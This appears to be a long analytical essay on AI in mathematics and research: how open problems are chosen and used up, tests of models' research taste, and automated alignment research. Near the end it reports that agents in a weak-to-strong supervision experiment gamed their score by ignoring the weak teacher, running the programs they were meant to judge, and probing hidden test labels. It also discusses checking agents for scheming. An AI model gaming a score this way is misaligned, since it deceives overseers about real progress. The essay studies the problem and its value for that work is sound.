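The natural slope is a new concept that came from work with a machine, and mathematicians have proved a theorem about it. But people chose the area, guessed that there was a connection, used the network to find where to look, and wrote the conjecture. Similarly, machine-learning experiments on elliptic curves (a kind of cubic equation) led mathematicians in 2022 to an unexpected oscillating pattern, now called murmurations. Nina Zubrilina later proved that a related pattern holds for modular forms.

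### Practice problems for a given theorem

AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems in Lean, poses far more problems than any of these programs, but it uses them for its own training. The company reported in *Nature* in 2025 that a language model writes up to millions of variants of a very hard problem, and AlphaProof trains on them while still attempting the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, this helped it solve three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition.

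A variant is useful if practising on it makes the original problem easier, even if the variant interests no one. The system can test this by trying the original again. As in the Lean self-play experiments, where a model did best when it could see the human targets, the system needs a given problem to measure usefulness, and can then use that measure in place of a vague judgement of importance.

The approach extends well beyond olympiads. Davidson and Evans's *How AI Is Redefining Research* describes how a later project, AlphaProof Nexus, helped resolve research problems from the 1950s and 1970s, which were also posed by mathematicians.

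### Who posed the problems of 2026

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than between 1992 and 2025, and the earlier record for a single year was four. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems and found about three solutions a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI. For 2026 the number was 13, all with AI.

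Neither count could show that a machine had posed a good problem. djbinder ranked problems by how often papers mention them, and Wikipedia lists problems that are already famous. A question an AI system asked in the summer of 2026 would not be on either list by December, however good it was. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh would call this a checklist model of progress. In *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026), the checklist is a set of major problems that people drew up fairly recently. The alternative is to treat mathematics as open-ended, with a direction that depends for now on how people define human purpose, desire and experience.

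The Riemann hypothesis is the extreme case of a problem that people chose. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million-dollar prize for solving it in 2000. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the proof on 20 November 2026 after repeated attempts with internal Claude models. In Pagel's account of work like this, AI agents propose strategies, split them into smaller claims, supervise each other and abandon dead ends, while the human mathematician "frames the question and steers". Almost nobody had expected the hypothesis to be false, but mathematicians wanted a proof because they had spent a century deriving results that depended on the hypothesis, and so had established its importance long before anyone gave it to an AI.

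The problems of Paul Erdős took a lot of human work to compile as well as to pose. Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers, letters and conversation, and offered cash for some of the answers. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collected them on a website. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reports that Bloom hoped modern methods would settle the more obscure ones and leave a core of difficult, interesting problems. Erdős had stated some of them ambiguously, so Bloom worked out the most sensible version of each. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems on the site went from "open" to "solved", though in some cases someone had only found or checked an older solution.

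In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model settled one of the deepest Erdős problems, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of pairs grows more slowly than *n*^(1+ε) for every positive ε. The model disproved this with a counterexample that used ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, which nobody had successfully applied to the problem before. Most Erdős problems matter much less. The mathematicians running the earlier project that Clark mentioned found only one of its 13 solutions interesting. A famous mathematician's name is evidently a poor guide to a problem's value, so any loop that works through such a list still needs to choose well among the problems on it.

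The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. People therefore steered the model very little on most of these problems, but they had posed them, and OpenAI had drawn up the list.

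The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, complaining that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that people widely mocked this complaint, and compares it to G. H. Hardy asking who had told Ramanujan to prove his identities. The complaint is also odd because mathematicians had publicly asked nearly all of these questions. But publishing a problem does not decide who should solve it, or when. Whoever wanted to work on a problem for a few years used to make that choice, and a company can now make it for 4,000 problems at once.

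### Choosing from the list

Machines have begun to do some of the work of choosing problems. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to compare open problems in pairs and combines their judgements into a ranking of mathematical importance. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) used this list in *On mass-produced math* to gauge OpenAI's release, and counted 90 of the top 500 problems that the release addressed.

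The ranking shows that models can put a large backlog in a plausible order. It is weaker evidence that they can recognise an important problem on their own, because one of the criteria is a problem's scholarly and historical fame. A model that has read what mathematicians say about the Riemann hypothesis can rank it first without any taste. A better test would use problems posed after the models' training, with no names attached, and compare the ranking with what mathematicians work on five years later.

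Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* project on open problems relies on people for the same job. The mathematicians who contribute a problem rate how notable a solution would be, from moderately interesting within a subfield to a major breakthrough, and estimate how many people have seriously tried to solve it. These ratings record how much a problem mattered to people before it was solved, so they are a useful check on a machine's ranking.

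AI systems and their users may also be choosing problems that are too similar. Litt (2026), in *The End of Mathematics*, notes that three groups found very similar proofs of Feige's 1/*e* conjecture in probability theory at almost the same time, and that two of them said AI had found theirs. After a Claude model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an OpenAI model reproduced the result, and Anthropic reproduced many of OpenAI's results. Some of this narrowing across loops is probably deliberate, since a company might want to check that its model can match a rival's. But a shared list of famous problems also encourages it, and duplicated work uses up the backlog no faster than one group working alone.

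Litt also describes a loop that needs even less human input. Someone can ask a coding agent to pick a conjecture, resolve it and check the work, and some people already produce several short papers a day this way. Litt suspects that most of these papers go unread, often even by the person who publishes them. The agent chooses the specific question, and its proof may well be correct, so checking the proofs would not reveal a problem with this loop even if all its output were worthless.

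### What experts think of machine-posed questions

Posing problems is trivial if quality does not matter. In *A beginning for mathematics* (September 2026), Litt points out that a computer could conjecture every mathematical statement in alphabetical order. Litt also writes that AI systems "arguably underperform us" at asking questions and building theories, but advises mathematicians not to base their plans on this, because models improve faster than universities adapt. In *Mathematics of the Future* (2026), Etingof and Gerovitch expect that mathematicians will still have to formulate and prioritise questions even if people come to make little difference to the research itself, but concede that AI may eventually be better at that too.

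*After42*, a 2026 study by Nie, Wang and colleagues that Fujimura cites, examines whether AI agents can come up with questions that interest mathematicians, statisticians, physicists and theoretical computer scientists. Expert ratings of such questions can show whether a research loop stalls only if there is a human comparison, because experts who find just a fifth of a machine's questions interesting might say the same of questions in an average paper. The ratings also need to cover several rounds, because a system could use its best ideas in the first hundred questions and repeat itself afterwards.

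*Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2026) reports a larger set of ratings from other sciences. The SciMuse system used a map of 58 million papers to write research ideas, and research-group leaders called about a quarter of them interesting. If the same share held in mathematics, where ideas are easy to generate, a loop would have plenty of interesting questions, but it would have to find them among about three times as many uninteresting ones. It might also lack an advantage that SciMuse had, which was fitting each idea to the interests of a particular researcher.

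Ratings also measure first impressions, and mathematicians can find a question attractive but never work on it. People spent months proving Graffiti's conjectures, which is stronger evidence of interest than a high rating. Some conjectures from a successor to Graffiti are still open. Left to Solve, a website that collects open problems for AI agents, includes them in a collection called *Written on the Wall II*. Anyone's AI agent can now try to prove a conjecture that this much simpler program posed about two decades ago.

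### How long the backlog could last

Suppose a loop never poses a good problem and lives entirely on those that people have already posed. The most famous would not last long. If djbinder's 32 resolutions in six months became a steady rate, the other 68 of the top 100 would be gone in about 13 months. The remaining problems are probably harder on average, so a steady proportion may be more realistic. If each half-year resolved 32% of what was left, the number remaining after two more years would be

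68 × 0.68⁴ ≈ 15.

Better models could shorten this, and a few problems such as P versus NP could remain unsolved much longer. Either way, few problems of this standing would be left for a loop to choose from by the end of 2028.

The long tail of open problems is far bigger. Left to Solve lists 57,410, from Erdős's questions to conjectures about integer sequences. A large company could afford to try all of them. *The month AI conquered math*, in The Algorithmic Bridge, reports that OpenAI put the total token cost of its ten August 2026 results at roughly $2,000. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result in the October release. Even at $1,000 an attempt, one pass through the list would cost about $57 million.

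The success rate matters more. Leech and colleagues report that 63% of the 372 problems in the October release have full solutions, which is about 234 out of the 4,000 that OpenAI tried, or 5.9%. At that rate, one pass through the longer list would solve about 3,400 problems. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every six months and each solves the same fraction of what remains. The time until half the list is gone is then

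0.5 × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *q*) years,

where *q* is the fraction solved per generation. With *q* at 5.9% this gives about 5.7 years, and with *q* at 20% about 1.6 years.

| Pool of problems | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 68 left of the 100 most discussed | 32 solved every six months | Empty in about 13 months |
| 68 left of the 100 most discussed | 32% of the remainder solved every six months | About 15 left after two years |
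| 57,410 on Left to Solve | 5.9% of the remainder solved every six months | Half gone in about 5.7 years |
| 57,410 on Left to Solve | 20% of the remainder solved every six months | Half gone in about 1.6 years |

These figures are crude, and the last two could be too high or too low. OpenAI's 4,000 were major problems, so an obscure conjecture about a sequence may be easier. But OpenAI used an unreleased model, while Left to Solve relies on whatever models its visitors use. Its agents had produced 368 checked proofs in a day, mostly of known results, but had solved no open problems. Only 1,939 of the open problems had a statement in Lean, so the proof checker could not yet check proofs for the great majority. Litt expects translating problems into Lean to take few resources eventually.

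The two pools together suggest that a loop without taste could keep producing correct new theorems for several years, but that the typical theorem would matter less well before the supply ran out. A graph of problems solved would not show this decline. The current results, though remarkable, would also look much the same whether or not the machines could pose good problems. The difference should start to show within a year or two, as the famous problems run out.

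### Whether solutions create new problems

All of these estimates ignore new problems. The backlog would never run out if each solution raised at least one good question, and some solutions do raise questions almost automatically. Erdős's conjecture about unit distances was a yes-or-no question. Now that the answer is known to be no, mathematicians want to know how fast the count grows. The exponent must be above 1, and a 1984 theorem shows that it is at most 4/3. People substantially improved on the model's construction within weeks. Partial results also leave questions open. ProofAtlas classes 243 of its 500 problems as open with some cases already solved.

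A machine could produce follow-ups like these without much taste, by posing the problem again with a better constant, a higher dimension or a weaker assumption, much as AlphaProof varies a problem. But each follow-up tends to matter less than the original, and the supply can end suddenly. In October OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The obvious next step was to lower the 7/8. Six weeks later the proof of the Riemann hypothesis lowered it to 1/2, which ended that line of questions because 1/2 is the best possible value.

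New methods are more valuable, though at first they use up the backlog instead of adding to it. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that a week after the unit-distance result, human researchers adapted its central technique to disprove another major conjecture. In the October release, four other papers cite the result about the zeta function. Two other new results from the same release are used to solve Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. All of this work addressed questions that people had already asked.

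Better questions usually come from understanding why a proof works. The mathematician Roman Sauer, in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his own favourite techniques in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The technique replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages. Why the same replacement works for both problems is a natural research question that was not on anybody's list. Sauer could ask it because he knew the technique and could follow the solutions.

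Most of the new proofs will be harder to learn from. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, and Alpöge estimates that a version for people would exceed 250,000 pages. Pagel expects it to contain new links between areas of mathematics, but nobody knows where they are. Aaronson has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 of OpenAI's results could do many new things with them, though he adds that people could also give that task to AI models. A loop that could find a surprising link in its own proofs and generate a question about it would be doing what AM did with the squares of primes, at a vastly higher level. That would be much stronger evidence against a stall than solving another famous problem.

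The human supply of questions may be shrinking. On MathOverflow, where mathematicians ask each other research questions, the numbers of questions and answers have both fallen, and Litt attributes much of the drop since early 2025 to AI. Several of Litt's colleagues have also stopped discussing unfinished work, because someone else could now use a model to complete a paper from a few key ideas and publish it first. People may be asking models instead, but questions asked in private do not join the backlog, so other people and loops cannot work on them.

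## Can models tell good research ideas from bad?

If people post fewer questions, loops will have to rely more on questions they generate themselves, and most of those will be poor. Sorting them takes research taste, the skill of judging which problems, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. Several groups tried to measure this skill in 2026, with very different results. Some counted a choice as right if experts preferred it, and others if it led to a better outcome.

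### Choosing between safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents one of the tests closest to choosing research problems in practice. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and says which is better. Much of this research has no score, because nobody can yet check claims about the risks of future systems.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as why defences that do well on benchmarks fail against new attacks. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal was read by four researchers separately, who then split into pairs to discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. This took each researcher about ten minutes per proposal.

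At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals for the same question, researchers from the other pair of researchers agreed 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Agreement reached 68% only for judgements that the researcher had revised after discussion and felt strongly confident about. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with that researcher's preference 77% of the time.

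The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels, and the worst with about 41%. The standard error of a share *p* measured on *n* pairs is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.6 × 0.4/92) ≈ 0.051,

so the 95% interval is about 10 points either way, or 50% to 70%. A model that guessed would usually land between 40% and 60%, and the luckiest of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. The real calculation is messier. The 92 pairs reuse 50 proposals, which widens the error, but Baig and colleagues averaged each model's answers over both orders of the proposals and two versions of the prompt, which removes some of the luck.

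Fable 5's score is probably not all luck, because it rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at maximum effort. It also rose from 46% to 58% when the model scored each proposal separately. None of the other models tested this way improved in both settings.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is also uncertain, and could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 30 points. The researchers had an advantage because they had discussed the proposals and the models had not. The test therefore shows that models do worse than researchers who have discussed the proposals, on pairs where at least one researcher saw a clear difference.

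Models with greater general ability did not always score better. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

Baig and colleagues found one bias that lowered the models' scores. The models focused on how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, against the instructions in the rubric everyone used. Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. To average 60% overall, it must have got only about a quarter right on the other 18, whose proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. Part of the low score therefore seems to come from a habit of following instructions too closely, which developers may be able to train away.

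### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested a smaller choice, the next step within a research session. It searched sessions in which its researchers worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing, and found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Claude models saw only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the proposed step or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

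The test doesn't show that Mythos Preview chooses better than Anthropic's researchers, because it includes only moments when the researcher chose badly. Suppose a researcher and a model each take a wrong turn one time in five, independently. If someone picks only the moments when the researcher went wrong, the model will choose well at 80% of them and win. At the other 20% both are wrong, and the judge might split those evenly. The model would then win 90% of the comparisons against an equally good researcher.

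A moment that misleads a researcher will often mislead a model too, which lowers the figure by an unknown amount. So 64% doesn't even show that the model is as good as the researchers. Anthropic says this isn't a like-for-like comparison and uses the human choice as a fixed reference for comparing models. The test is reasonable for that purpose, since every model faced the same moments. The 13-point rise is probably real, though with 129 moments its size is uncertain by about 12 points. The judge is also a Claude model and might prefer steps that resemble its own.

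A fairer comparison would use moments picked at random, including those where the researcher chose well. *The Tasteful Agent* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this by using records of AI agents instead of people. Its 502 questions are about points in software and machine-learning tasks where an agent could have gone in either of two directions. Of these, 172 are based on two separate attempts at the same task, one that succeeded and one that failed. The other 330 come from single attempts in which the agent went wrong and then recovered, so they have the same selection problem as Anthropic's test.

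A model sees everything up to the fork and picks a direction. It is scored correct only if it picks the right direction with the options in both orders, so guessing gives 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, at 59.7%. Two people reviewed a sample of the forks and nearly always agreed with the labels, but they had already seen the outcomes. Their review checked the labels but didn't test how well a person would choose beforehand.

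The difficulty depended on how soon the deciding evidence appeared. When a decisive fact was already visible at the fork, the 14 models averaged 62.3%. When the answer became clear only after substantial further work, they averaged 21.0%, no better than guessing. Pan and colleagues tested more reasoning on two models and found that it didn't help, even though both reasoned longest about the hardest forks. These results fit the poor judgement that agents showed in long open-ended projects, where good and bad directions can look alike for days.

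### Choosing experiments on a budget

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports much better results for the models. It separates taste from coding by splitting the work between two agents. The model under test designs the experiments and interprets the results, while Claude Opus 4.8 always writes and runs the code. The eight tasks come from AI research, such as selecting data for training a language model, and each run gets 40 hours on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts from organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind for comparison. At least two experts tried each task with the same coding agent and budget, and the best attempt became the baseline.

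The score is a compute multiplier. If the expert needs 40 GPU-hours to reach some result and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.30 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14.0 months before that.

The quality of the final result, measured against the experts' improvement over a very weak solution, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no such acceleration. One likely reason is that progress slows late in a run. If an expert spends the last 20 hours on a tiny improvement, a model that is slightly better throughout can reach the same result in half the time. The faster trend is therefore good evidence that models waste less computing, but weaker evidence that they find much better ideas.

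Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify the ideas in 540 of the models' official submissions. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts didn't invent any components either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part. Inventing a component may not improve results within forty hours on a single GPU, so the test can't show whether people are better than models at invention.

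The experts interpreted results more carefully than Claude Fable 5.1, which rarely repeated an experiment. The strongest of the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

Jaffe and Sherburn's definition of research taste includes choosing interesting problems, but TasteVal gives models a set problem and a clean score. On four tasks, they removed the score and told the models only that a hidden one existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had the score throughout, so the lower figures understate how well the models would compare with people who also lacked it. If the drops are real, having the score helps a model about as much as doubling its computing power.

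### Predicting which idea will work

A model that could predict results very well could skip many experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) tested this ability with pairs of competing ideas, such as two ways of getting past a language model's safeguards. A system built for the task predicted which idea would do better on a set of benchmarks, and it was right on 64.4% of 45 difficult pairs. It did much better than a baseline from 25 experts, even though each human prediction combined the views of five experts who had together spent over 45 minutes on it. With 45 pairs, the 64.4% figure has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

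*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) asked five frontier models to predict how much an idea would change a score. They were better at predicting whether a change would help than at identifying which ideas would have a large effect, and all of them underestimated large changes. This is a problem for a research loop, because a few large effects may matter more than hundreds of small ones. The models were hardly more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models', contrary to a common worry.

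Jaffe and Sherburn also had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from TasteVal. The simplest method assumes that the next score will equal the last one. The best models' errors are now about halfway between the errors of that method and the smallest errors possible given the noise in the experiments. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of the gap by about October 2030. Prediction is improving far more slowly than the compute multiplier, so much of the recent gain probably comes from using experiments well rather than from predicting their results.

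People also have trouble predicting which research ideas will turn out well. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2026), which Pan and colleagues cite, found that judgements of ideas often flip once someone carries them out. On paper, AI ideas had looked more novel than people's, but they lost that advantage in execution. Any rating of an untested proposal, including every label in TASTE, could flip too.

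### Whether experts are the right target

Matching experts' preferences is still useful. Baig and colleagues point out that a model able to predict researchers' judgements could stand in for their feedback and speed up much of the work. But experts disagree, which limits what a score can mean. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability *a*. Two experts then agree with probability

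*a*² + (1 − *a*)².

Agreement of 77% implies that *a* is about 0.87, so even a perfect judge of proposals would match only about 87% of TASTE's labels. Before discussion, when agreement was 53%, *a* would have been about 0.62, and a perfect judge would have matched only about 62% of the labels. The formula also assumes that experts' mistakes are independent. If experts favor the same fashionable ideas, they will agree more often without being right more often.

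In some fields, people may barely agree on which research ideas are good. Hall and Myers gave 19 models summaries of 22 papers by the political economist Jim Snyder and asked each model for 15 proposals for studies of American politics. Doctoral students and AI graders compared these with condensed versions of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. GPT-4's proposals beat Snyder's papers on research design only 9% of the time, while proposals from almost every model released by OpenAI and Anthropic since January 2026 have beaten them more often than not. The models' proposals mostly lost to Snyder's papers on the importance of the research question.

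However, the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a question partly because a person asked it, much as Braverman argues that people are the reference point for importance in mathematics. The graders didn't know who had written each proposal, so a preference for human authors can't directly explain the models' losses. A simpler explanation is that importance is vague and can't be judged from ten minutes with a short summary.

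Another way to judge models' ideas is to compare them with what researchers go on to do. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what the same research communities published in 2026. The models did well on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. This method avoids asking anyone for an opinion, but it rewards models for proposing work that people were about to do anyway and gives no credit for a brilliant idea that nobody else had in 2026. Citation counts have a similar fault, because they partly measure how many people already work on a topic.

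*can frontier models autocomplete safety research* describes a related test of whether models can complete existing safety papers. Readers questioned its check for memorisation, which treated a model's correct guess of an author's surname as a sign that it had seen the paper. One correct guess was "Wang", a very common name. The researchers agreed that the check was weak, but they don't think memorisation explains their results. Another point raised in the discussion was that most research follows a clear structure, so a model could fill in the expected next experiment without being able to tell whether the paper was worth writing.

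### Learning taste from outcomes

Training models on research outcomes would work better than training them on opinions if developers could get enough outcomes. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains 8-billion-parameter models on pairs of ideas whose benchmark results are already known. Pan and colleagues used their forks similarly. They showed a model which direction had succeeded, had it write out its reasoning, and trained a copy of the model to reproduce that reasoning without being given the answer.

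The trained model's accuracy on unseen software tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. Pan and colleagues then gave its advice to another agent on 41 new tasks, and the agent's success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. Perfect advice would have raised it to 39.0%. But the forks came from earlier runs on the same tasks, so the adviser did not have to identify which decisions mattered. In a new project, identifying them may be much of the difficulty.

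Noise makes this kind of training expensive but not impossible. Suppose one idea is truly better than another by *d*, and each experiment adds random error with standard deviation *σ*. The better idea wins a single comparison with probability

Φ(*d*/(*σ*√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *d* is half of *σ*, the better idea wins only 64% of the time. Learning from labels that are right 64% of the time takes about 13 times as many of them as learning from perfect labels. Running each idea eight times and averaging raises the figure to 84%. For a five-minute experiment this costs almost nothing, but few laboratories would train a frontier model eight times to find out whether an idea had really helped.

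Delay is the harder problem. People have often had to choose between research areas, but usually only the area they chose left a record of results. With automated loops, someone can copy a project at a decision point and send each copy in a different direction, which is essentially how Pan and colleagues produced their parallel attempts. Researchers could do the same with whole questions, giving each question to several groups of agents for a few weeks. They would still need a way to decide which group had found out more. If they used a fixed score, the model would learn to prefer whatever the score measured.

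### Which trend would favour each side

Most of these tests are too small to show how quickly taste is improving:

| Test | Items | Best score | Score from guessing | 95% error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety proposals (Baig and colleagues) | 92 | 60% | 50% | ±10 |
| Next steps (Anthropic) | 129 | 64% | Unclear | ±8 |
| Competing ideas (*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*) | 45 | 64.4% | 50% | ±14 |
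| Forks (Pan and colleagues) | 502 | 59.7% | 25% | ±5 |

A test that asks models to choose between two options needs about 1,070 independent pairs to reduce the margin of error to 3 points. TASTE has 92 pairs, so a new model could be ten points better than the last and still score lower by chance.

The view that taste is one more skill predicts that models will get better at choosing between questions, as they have at choosing between experiments since late 2025. On a large enough test, newer models should agree with experts more often and also beat them at predicting which proposals succeed. Accuracy should rise fastest on choices where the evidence comes late, because models now do no better than guessing on those. Models should also keep improving as quickly without a score as with one. The two models that Jaffe and Sherburn tested without a score lost a similar proportion of their multiplier,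 which is weak evidence that the rates of improvement are the same.

If people have to keep choosing the problems, then over several generations models should become more efficient at experiments and better at study design but remain poor at choosing questions. The political science results fit this pattern so far, and on TASTE some of the strongest models did no better than guessing. But a lack of improvement supports this view only where people agree on the answers, because no model can improve at matching labels that are mostly noise.

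The most useful test would be to carry out the proposals. Researchers could collect 500 proposals, ask models and experts to rank them, have agents run each one three times, and then ask reviewers who hadn't seen the rankings what they learned from the results. At Opus 5.5's average cost of $282 per run, the 1,500 runs would cost about $423,000. At that price, the test would cover only ideas an agent can try in a few days on one GPU.

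## Consequences for automated alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. A leading plan for getting enough of it done is to have AI systems do most of the work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version. People first build agents that can run alignment experiments, then check that the agents are not scheming (pursuing a hidden goal). These agents help show that the next, more capable generation is safe. That generation does the same for its successor, and people hand over more of the research each time.

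Each step of the plan ends with an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming, and the quality of that estimate is limited by which questions were studied. Even many careful experiments on flattery would reveal little about whether a model would disable its own monitoring. The plan therefore depends on choosing the right problems, and many of the important problems in alignment are hard even to state.

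### Problems with and without a benchmark

Some alignment failures are easy to test for. A model is sycophantic if it abandons a correct answer because the user disagrees, so a researcher can ask questions with known answers, push back, and count how often the model changes a correct answer. Public benchmarks exist for sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful) and several other failures.

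Researchers can describe, but not measure well, other problems such as getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check the report. Some failures don't have a name yet. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) points out that a failure may lack a benchmark because it has only just appeared in the most capable models, or because it seemed too minor in weaker ones to be worth testing. Such a failure could still become dangerous in a stronger model, and a loop that works by raising scores would have no way to measure progress on it.

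Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, wants to start by automating the research that people can check by experiment or formal methods. Agents could do a huge amount of it, and the results could help people safely automate the rest, which Carlsmith calls "conceptual" alignment research. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, uses the same term for working out what alignment should mean and how to measure it, including the design of benchmarks. Running alignment experiments takes mostly the same abilities as running other AI experiments, so Cotton-Barratt expects that part to become automated anyway. The agents would then lack good measures to aim at.

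The safety researcher David Demitri Africa makes a similar judgement about formal definitions. In his view, AI can help brainstorm ways to make a vague worry precise, but it can't yet judge whether the precise version captures the original worry. He did not expect that to change within 18 months.

### Agents with a weak teacher

The best-known test of automated alignment research is *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which Anthropic published in April 2026. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a problem that stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A small, weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and labels examples, often wrongly. These labels are the only supervision for training a stronger model. In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

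The score has a floor and a ceiling. Let *W* be the weak teacher's own accuracy, *C* the accuracy of the strong model after training on correct labels, and *S* the accuracy it reaches with only the teacher's help. The share of the gap recovered is

(*S* − *W*) / (*C* − *W*).

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a strong model that reached 65% would have recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. Each agent had its own workspace but could share findings and code with the others and send predictions to a server that returned the score.

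The difference is too large to be luck, but the comparison was uneven. The two people would have worked about 112 hours in total at eight hours a day, and they tuned known methods instead of inventing new ones. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions, which let them tune their methods to the test set.

The methods carried over to other tasks unevenly. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code, which was still double the human baseline. Another recovered 75% on mathematics but made the model worse on code. This method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

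Wen and colleagues also tried a method that had recovered 78% of the gap on the chat task on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong on different kinds of example, uses Bayes' rule to combine this with the strong model's own predictions, and trains the strong model on the corrected labels. The gain in production was 0.5 points, which could easily be noise. Sonnet's predictions were too weak to correct many labels, perhaps because the researchers had elicited them in a very simple way. A single trial of one method can't show that such methods fail in large models, but this trial gives no evidence that they work there.

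### What people fixed in advance

People had chosen the problem, the score, the models and the datasets. Anthropic says it picked a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" because a single objective number measures success, and that most alignment problems are much less tidy.

People also decided which high scores to throw out. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to each problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. On the coding task, an agent ran the programs it was supposed to judge. Agents also worked out hidden test labels by submitting both possible answers to a question and seeing which one raised the score. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, but they caught and disqualified them. Every trick had raised the score, so catching them took an understanding of what the score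 was meant to measure.

The researchers also gave the agents different, deliberately vague suggestions, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal workings) or reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents got no suggestions and soon settled on a few similar ideas, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. That team recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two people had, but far less than 97%.

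A few words to each agent therefore seem to have made a large difference, although Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind. More detailed guidance seems to have hurt. In smaller development runs, agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed workflow, and much worse when they worked from a list of specific ideas Claude had written beforehand. The vague suggestions may not have needed to come from a person. Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families, and a program that assigned each agent a family at random might have worked as well.

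Wen and colleagues suggest that a research loop may need variety more than taste, and Anthropic adds that having many ideas might make up for a lack of taste. This is plausible when training takes less than two hours and a server returns a score. Without a score, people would have to judge all those ideas, which is the overload Tan worries about.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

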